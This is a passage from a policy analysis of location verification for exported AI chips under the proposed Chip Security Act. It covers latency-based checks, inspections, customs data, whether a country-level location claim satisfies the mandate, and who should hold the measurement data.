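The comparison in the third row holds only if CSET's "mail-in inspections" are much the same as the random return requests that Avellar and Grunewald propose. If they are, this is the two papers' clearest disagreement, since CSET rejects a method that Avellar and Grunewald put in their top category.

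The two assessments of delay checks are closer than their wording suggests, because they mostly measure different things. Avellar and Grunewald rate how reliably a method would detect a violation by three kinds of adversary: well-funded groups with links to a state, companies buying through fronts, and brokers set up to sell to forbidden destinations. "High" means that all three would find the method difficult to evade. CSET assesses how much a whole system would add to enforcement after allowing for its limitations, which is a harder standard to meet.

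Avellar and Grunewald mention many of the same limitations, but their rating does not seem to reflect them. They acknowledge the blind spot during shipping and storage, and say that an adversary could use dark fiber or take control of landmarks. They define "Medium" as meaning that a sophisticated actor has ways to evade the method, so "Medium" would arguably be the better rating for delay checks, at least against a state. They say that the ratings are their own judgment and not the result of tests.

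"High" seems fair for the narrower claim that a smuggler would find it difficult to make an enrolled chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Johor. It would be much easier to stop the chip from answering at all, and catching the smuggling would then depend on the register and the follow-up.

The two papers recommend similar systems. Avellar and Grunewald would run delay checks continuously as a first line of detection, add occasional remote inspections, and save on-site visits for risky exports and suspicious results.

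### Inspections and return requests

Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests, in which BIS or an accredited auditor would pick serial numbers from the register. The owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, where staff would check them and send them back. BIS could lend replacement chips in the meantime. If a chip arrived late or not at all, an investigation or site visit would follow.

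The proposal works whether or not a chip is online, so it could cover air-gapped data centers and warehouses. It is also very good at catching large diversions. Suppose, in another invented case, that a neocloud has secretly sold 50 of its 1,000 chips. Twenty random requests would have about a 64 percent chance of including at least one missing chip, and 60 would have about a 96 percent chance. If the neocloud had sold half its chips, five requests would have about a 97 percent chance.

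The deadline is probably the weakest part of the plan. A flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a smuggler who still had access to a chip might get it back in time. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring an established courier, which would make it harder to hide where a package came from. Embassy staff would also have to recognize replicas and swapped serial numbers, and embassies would need secure storage. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore start in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

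They recommend that on-site inspectors check the credentials of the people showing them around, test whether the machines work, and look for tampering on the labels. These checks directly address the tricks alleged in the Super Micro case. Video inspections cost less, but an operator could replace the live feed with an AI-generated one. An auditor can make this harder by giving unpredictable instructions, such as asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code.

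Inspections can be useful even without a complete register. An inspector who knows only that a company bought a very large number of chips can tell if its building is too small to hold them. Grunewald makes a similar calculation for the Bangkok firm that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Super Micro case. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred, so anyone could have questioned whether the firm could run them without visiting a site or pinging a chip.

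Customs data offer another way to look for diversion in transit. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Such discrepancies can have innocent causes, such as the two customs agencies recording goods that pass through a third country differently. The data also can't identify a particular chip or smuggler. But they cover goods that nobody enrolled in delay checks, and those goods are the largest gap in a system of such checks.

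Avellar and Grunewald cite nuclear inspections as a warning. The International Atomic Energy Agency used to mainly check declared facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It later began to consider a wider range of information about each country. Location checks likewise cover only the chips that someone has declared, so BIS could verify a register full of chips in Johor and still miss a large smuggling ring that never enrolled any.

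### Who is using the chip, and for what

Even a perfect location check can't show who is renting a chip. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The technical plan treats cloud use as outside its scope.

This is a large gap if the aim is to limit China's access to computing power. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Megaspeed, for example, rented servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Better location checks might push more Chinese companies to rent, although the remote-access rule of November 2026 has made renting harder too.

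To find out who is using a chip, regulators need information from the company that rents it out. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of how much computing power a cloud company provides to each customer. The auditor would multiply the chip's peak speed, the fraction of that speed used, the time in seconds and the number of chips. For example, an H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. A customer that used 1,000 of them at 40 percent of peak speed for 30 days would have performed about 10²⁴ operations. The auditor could compare the total with billing records and any legal limit. A customer could stay under a limit by splitting its work among several cloud companies, so the companies would need to share information.

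Even a correct total would not reveal the purpose of the work. For that, Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing a customer's stated use with its line of business, but they rate this method "Low" because a front company can choose a business that fits. It could still catch careless smugglers. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers sent more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. An order that large from a drug maker ought to prompt questions before the chips ship. Detecting misuse after delivery is harder, because some of the most dangerous uses, including weapons development, may not take an unusual amount of computing power.

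## Could a claim no finer than a country satisfy the mandate?

A coarse location claim states that a chip is inside or outside a large area, such as a country, without naming the site. The version of the Chip Security Act that the House committee approved seems to require no more detail than this. Timing measurements can easily support such a claim when the chip is far from the relevant border. But BIS could not determine from the claim whether the chip is still at the site and with the company that its export authorization covers.

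Suppose a licensed neocloud has installed a chip in Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait from Singapore. It could make any of four claims about the chip:

| Claim | Would it meet the approved text? | Would it match the chip to its authorization? | Can delay establish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not in China" | Nearly, but other countries count too | No | Easily |
| "In an approved group of countries" | Yes, if the group leaves out every destination of concern | Only if the authorization covers the whole group | Usually, depending on the group's outer border |
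| "In Malaysia" | Yes | The country, but not the site or user | Not this close to Singapore |
| "At this data center" | Yes, with more detail than the text requires | The site, but not the user | No |

The second column is an inference from the bill's wording. Commerce has not said how it would interpret it, and Congress has not released the final version.

### What the bill's wording requires

The approved text, as Rehman quotes it, covers only whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern. If the chip in Johor Bahru answers a landmark in Singapore within 4 ms, it can't be in China, and the verifier doesn't need to know whether it is in Malaysia, Singapore or Indonesia.

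"Not in China" would still not quite satisfy the mandate, because Huizenga's June 2026 amendment counts every country under a US arms embargo as a destination of concern. The embargo list has long included Myanmar, whose border is roughly 140 km west of Bangkok. China is about 830 km from Bangkok, so a reply that rules out China might not rule out Myanmar. The definition makes no exception for unlikely destinations such as Myanmar, where smugglers have little obvious reason to send AI chips.

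A "not in China" test also can't show whether a chip is there "illegally". If BIS licenses the sale of H200 chips to a company in Shanghai, those chips will fail the test although nobody has diverted them. The verifier would need a list of chips that are allowed to be in China.

Country-level claims were a worse fit for earlier versions of the bill. Under the July 2025 draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, a license holder would have had to report credible information that a chip was anywhere "other than the location specified in the application". A move within Malaysia, from Johor Bahru to Penang, could have triggered that duty, but a country-level check would not have detected it.

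No version of the Chip Security Act refers to an approved group of countries. A separate June 2026 amendment from Representative Brian Mast defines an "allied country" as any country in Country Group A of the US export regulations. Commerce could use a list like that to decide where a chip may go, but the bill doesn't require it to.

Commerce might also want finer claims later. The June amendment requires it to study, within two years, which improvements would help "identify and monitor smuggling intermediaries". A check that shows only whether chips are outside China would reveal little about a middleman in Malaysia.

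### How much delay each claim can tolerate

Whether delay can establish a claim depends mainly on the distance, *D*, from the chip to the nearest place the claim excludes. A challenge and its reply take at least as long as light would need to make the round trip between the landmark and the chip in a vacuum, at speed *c*. Any time beyond that minimum is the excess delay, *e*, which includes the time added by detours, the slower speed of light in glass, congestion and the chip's signing.

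The verifier calculates a maximum distance from the full round-trip time, so the excess delay adds *c × e / 2* to the true distance. To exclude a place, the verifier needs the total to be less than the distance from the landmark to that place. That distance is at most the distance from the landmark to the chip plus *D*. Therefore

*c × e / 2 < D*, which means *e < 2D / c*.

The excess delay in milliseconds must be less than *D*/150, where *D* is the chip's distance in kilometers from the excluded place. Extra landmarks can help a chip get closer to this limit, but they can't relax it, because it depends only on that distance.

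| Where the chip is | Claim | Nearest excluded place | Approximate distance | Maximum excess delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johor Bahru | Not in China | Hainan | 1,950 km | 13 ms |
| Bangkok | Not in China | Yunnan | 830 km | 5.5 ms |
| Johor Bahru | In Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or Thailand | Southern Vietnam | 780 km | 5.2 ms |
| Bangkok | Not in any destination of concern | Myanmar | 140 km | 0.9 ms |
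| Hanoi | Not in China | Guangxi | 135 km | 0.9 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur | In Malaysia | Rupat, an Indonesian island | 110 km | 0.7 ms |
| Johor Bahru | In Malaysia | Singapore | 1 km | Less than 0.01 ms |

Proving that a chip in Johor Bahru is in Malaysia can be harder than proving that a chip in Hanoi is not in China, because Singapore is just across the strait from Johor Bahru. Proving that the chip is somewhere in a group of countries that includes both Malaysia and Singapore is much easier, because it doesn't matter which side of the strait the chip is on. If the group included Singapore but not Malaysia, a data center in northern Singapore would have the same problem.

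Delay measurements over the internet can't verify that a chip is at a particular data center. To distinguish two sites 5 km apart, the verifier would need an excess delay below about 0.03 ms. Even the best of the Alpay and Alpay runs was accurate only to within 44 km. An inspector could put a trusted landmark inside the building, but someone would then have to make sure nobody moved it.

### A chip near Hanoi

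The nearest part of the Chinese border is about 135 km northeast of Hanoi. To rule out China strictly, a landmark in Hanoi would need a reply in under 0.9 ms, the time light in a vacuum would take to reach the border and return. If the verifier assumed that the signal traveled through fiber, where light is slower, the cutoff would be about 1.35 ms.

If the chip were in a data center 30 km from the landmark, a round trip would take about 0.45 ms by the rule of thumb for internet traffic. That would leave another 0.45 ms for the server's CPU to pass the challenge to the chip, the chip to sign it, and the CPU to send it back. If those steps took 1 ms, the chip would miss the strict cutoff even if it were right next to the landmark.

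Subtracting the usual signing time would be especially risky here. Each tenth of a millisecond that the verifier wrongly subtracted would hide 15 km, more than a tenth of the distance to the border.

The limit would be even lower for a data center between Hanoi and the border. In Bac Giang, a city about 95 km from China, it would be roughly 0.6 ms.

The bill does not require mathematical certainty, so Commerce might accept a good estimate. Several landmarks around Hanoi might give Commerce enough confidence without meeting the strict limit, though there is no published test from the area. Under the June amendment, Commerce could also use delay checks in Johor and rely on inspections in northern Vietnam, where a late reply would often be a false alarm.

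### Johor and Singapore

Voltgrid News reports that CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A circle of that radius around central Johor Bahru would include nearly all of Singapore. A data center would have to be well over 32 km inland for such an estimate to place it in Malaysia with any confidence.

The same error does not matter for ruling out China, which is about 60 times as far away. Even a 200-mile (320 km) error would leave Hainan more than 1,600 km outside the circle.

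Supporters tend to conflate these two tasks when they describe accuracy as "country-level". The Heritage Foundation says delay checks can achieve country-level precision. In *The Chip Security Act*, the Foundation for American Innovation calls a median accuracy of about 60 miles (97 km) enough for "near perfect country-level accuracy". That claim is believable for showing that a chip in Malaysia is not in China, but wrong for deciding whether a chip near the strait is in Malaysia or Singapore. Even for a chip in Kuala Lumpur, which is about 110 km from Indonesia, half the estimates would be off by more than 97 km.

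Confusing Johor with Singapore would not matter under the approved text, since neither Malaysia nor Singapore is under a US arms embargo. It could matter under BIS's November 2026 rule, which requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to both countries. If a neocloud trucked a server across the causeway between them without a license, it might break export law, but the delay measured from the landmark in Singapore would probably change by only a fraction of a millisecond.

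### What BIS needs to know

BIS has to compare a chip with its authorization, which generally names a buyer, an end user and a destination. A signed reply identifies the chip, so even a coarse check lets BIS at least count the chips that reply. If BIS had licensed 1,000 chips for a neocloud in Johor and 950 of them replied from well outside China, BIS could ask about the other 50, but it would not know whether the 950 were still in the neocloud's building.

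The Biden administration's short-lived rule of January 2025 is a precedent for accepting a country-level claim. As rebuilding.tech describes it, the rule required applicants to verify only that chips had not left "the intended destination country". But it applied to data center operators that BIS would have approved in advance, so the location check was not the only safeguard. A country-level claim from a company that BIS has never examined would provide less assurance.

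BIS could also issue licenses that cover a whole country. If a license let a trusted company use its chips anywhere in Malaysia, a claim that the chips are in Malaysia would match the licensed location, and the company could move servers between its own sites there without asking permission. The June amendment would have Commerce recommend ways to make export controls more flexible about destination countries for chips with security mechanisms. Countrywide licenses seem a natural candidate, although the amendment does not mention them.

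### Diversion inside one country

Suppose the neocloud in Johor Bahru secretly sells 50 servers to a front company in Kuala Lumpur. By the rule of thumb, the network delay in each reply to the Singapore landmark might rise from well under 1 ms to nearly 5 ms. Both are well below the 13 ms cutoff for ruling out China, so the servers would still pass, and the claim that they are in Malaysia would still be true.

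Without a license, the sale would still break the November rule, because the rule covers chips that change hands within Malaysia. The new owner could also be a company on the US trade blacklist, such as Megaspeed.

This limitation matters even if Washington cares only about chips that reach China. Smugglers often move chips to a middleman in the host country first. An inspector visiting the data center in Johor Bahru might find 50 servers missing while they were still in Malaysia. A country-level check would not reveal the problem until the servers had reached China or stopped responding, when BIS would have little chance of recovering them.

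The neocloud could transfer the chips without moving them, by selling the company that owns the servers. Even a perfectly accurate claim about which data center holds the chips would not reveal that sale. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, by O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), suggests that location reports could let owners show that their chips have not gone to "restricted entities". Location alone can't show that, because a restricted entity can operate in any country.

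### What a yes-or-no result leaves out

To make a coarse claim about a chip, the verifier could send BIS only an identifier, a date and either "not in a destination of concern" or "not confirmed". But the verifier collects more data than that to reach the result, and a foreign government might reasonably care about all of it.

| Data | What the holder could learn |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no result | That a particular chip was running and was not in a forbidden country |
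| Timings from several landmarks | Roughly where the chip is, and when it may have moved |
| IP address | The internet provider or cloud company, and often the city |
| Health readings | How busy the chip is, and sometimes what kind of work it is doing |
| Location fields in Fleet Intelligence | A city, coordinates or the customer's own name for the site |

If Nvidia's system judges locations from telemetry and delay, as EconoTimes reports, Nvidia could give BIS a yes or no while keeping a much more detailed record itself. AI Frontiers quotes the company as acknowledging that it could develop a system to send "limited telemetry—including information on location and system configuration". The only configuration data a delay check needs is whatever proves that the chip and its firmware are genuine.

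Timings reveal less than an address, but they can reveal more when repeated or combined with other information. An area 44 km across may contain only a few data centers large enough for 10,000 chips, and an IP address could show which company runs one of them. Repeated checks can narrow down the site because the shortest of many reply times gives a tighter limit on distance than a single reply.

In the invented sale to Kuala Lumpur, the yes-or-no result stayed the same, but the jump in delay in the raw data would have shown that something had changed. As a compromise, the verifier could tell BIS whether the chip has passed and whether its delay has shifted enough to need an explanation. BIS could then ask the neocloud about the 50 servers without receiving a map of all its sites. A new internet provider could cause the same shift, so the verifier would have to expect some innocent explanations.

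### Hiding the site by answering late

An owner could also limit what the verifier learns by deliberately replying late, since extra delay only makes the chip seem farther away.

Suppose the chip in Johor Bahru could answer the landmark in Singapore in 2 ms, which would place it within 300 km. The owner's software could hold each signed reply until 10 ms had passed, so that the delay would place the chip only within 1,500 km. That area includes most of Malaysia, much of Indonesia, southern Vietnam and Bangkok, but no part of China. The owner could also hide the data center's IP address by sending the reply through a relay. The signature would still prove which chip had answered, and the relay would only add delay.

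Regulators would have to explicitly allow owners to delay their replies, or they might treat the delay as suspicious. They could set a fixed reply time for each region, so that an honest owner who wanted privacy would look the same as every other owner there. But this would also hide the move to Kuala Lumpur, and it wouldn't work near Hanoi, where an owner has no room to delay a reply.

A more elaborate option is a cryptographic proof that the measurements satisfy the limit. Such a proof could in principle hide the measured position from whoever receives the result. Adding delay is simpler, and probably enough for a data center in Johor.

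### Who should hold the measurements?

Nvidia is the most convenient holder because Fleet Intelligence already collects data from many of the machines, and Nvidia knows which serial numbers it has sold and can update the software. But it earns money from the customers it would be checking, and it could lose a large order by reporting missing chips. The law would also cover AMD and other chip designers, so BIS might have to combine several private systems with different standards.

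BIS has the authorizations, so it could check a chip's location against them directly, and it has no sales to protect. However, a government that fears American surveillance would find it the least acceptable holder of the location data. A US government database of chip locations might also attract foreign intelligence services.

CSET recommends a BIS-certified third party only for running the landmarks and the servers that collect the reports. It would allow BIS to keep track of where each chip is supposed to be. CSET wants an outside operator to avoid conflicts of interest, but dividing the work this way could also protect privacy. The operator could hold the timings without knowing who owned each chip, while BIS held the ownership records and received only a yes or no.

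For a coarse claim, that division seems the best of the three arrangements. After a short period, the operator could delete the timings for chips that passed. For any chip that failed, it could send BIS the identifier and the timings, which BIS would need to decide whether to investigate. CSET's executive summary does not propose these rules. Deleting timings would make it harder to look back for patterns, so the operator might need to keep at least a summary of each chip's usual delay.

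Malaysia or China might not regard a certified third party as independent. BIS would decide who qualified and could withdraw the certification. If the operator also sold location technology, it would have a commercial reason to recommend more tracking. A host state might be more comfortable if a local company owned the landmarks on its territory and an American operator received only signed results. The United States would then need a way to check that the local company had not moved a landmark or changed its clock.

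The June amendment offers flexibility to countries with data privacy or data localization laws. One way to use it would be to keep the timings in the country and send out only a yes or no.

### Does the data stay with companies?

The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy group linked to the Center for AI Safety, dismisses concerns about government surveillance under the bill. It writes that "the data stays with companies unless there's a problem to report," and that companies would notify the authorities only if they obtained credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

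Commerce could run the program that way, but the bill does not guarantee that it will. The group's article quotes wording that matches the July 2025 draft. Even under that draft, Commerce could require license holders to supply information for its record of chips' locations and users, whether or not anything was wrong.

The later versions don't support the claim any better. The Congressional Budget Office concluded that under the approved bill, even companies that don't need a license to make, sell or transfer chips would have to give Commerce information on request. Under the June amendment, Commerce could also demand information from anyone involved in the "oversight" of exported chips. That would probably include a third party running the landmarks, so Commerce could obtain data from an operator that CSET recommends partly for its independence.

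The meaning of "a problem" has changed too. In the July draft, the duty to report depended on credible information that something had gone wrong. Under the approved text, a company must report if a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted and the company can't fix the mechanism within a reasonable time. An honest neocloud near Hanoi whose replies always took 2 ms could therefore be reported to BIS without any evidence against it.

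The group is right that the bill does not require a real-time feed to the government. It also has a point that chip operators already collect more revealing data, such as power consumption, for their own purposes. But keeping the data with companies may not reassure a foreign government if the main company is Nvidia, which is subject to American legal orders.

Congress could make the claim true by limiting routine reports to a yes or no, letting Commerce demand timings only for chips that fail, and setting a date for deleting the remaining data. The June amendment instead applies the confidentiality rules of existing export law, which mainly restrict the release of information outside the government. They would not prevent Commerce from building the record.

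### Which objections a coarse claim would meet

A coarse claim addresses the fear of exposing data centers better than it addresses any other objection. If BIS learns only that a chip is not in a destination of concern, it can't use that result to find the building. But this protection depends on what happens to the raw data. A yes-or-no report from Fleet Intelligence would do little to reassure a government that objected to Nvidia holding the coordinates, and it would offer no protection if Commerce demanded the coordinates for its own record.

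Making the location claim less precise would not reduce US control over foreign operators. The United States would still choose the method, certify the operator and decide what happened to a company that failed. Under the June amendment, Commerce could also add any country to the list of destinations of concern. If it added Malaysia, a neocloud there that had passed every check could start failing without having moved a server.

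A country-level claim would also do little to ease the Chinese regulator's fear of remote shutdown, because a system designed to stop chips from working in China would only need to know which country they were in. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location reports could be used to find and deactivate chips in export-controlled countries, so that companies could keep selling to third countries. To address the regulator's fear, Congress would have to ban shutdown features, which the bill does not do.

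A coarse claim would also not give Malaysia the list of chip importers it requested, because "not in China" results would not include the importers' names. The register that links each chip to its owner would include them, and Washington could share that register with Malaysia without revealing any timings or coordinates.
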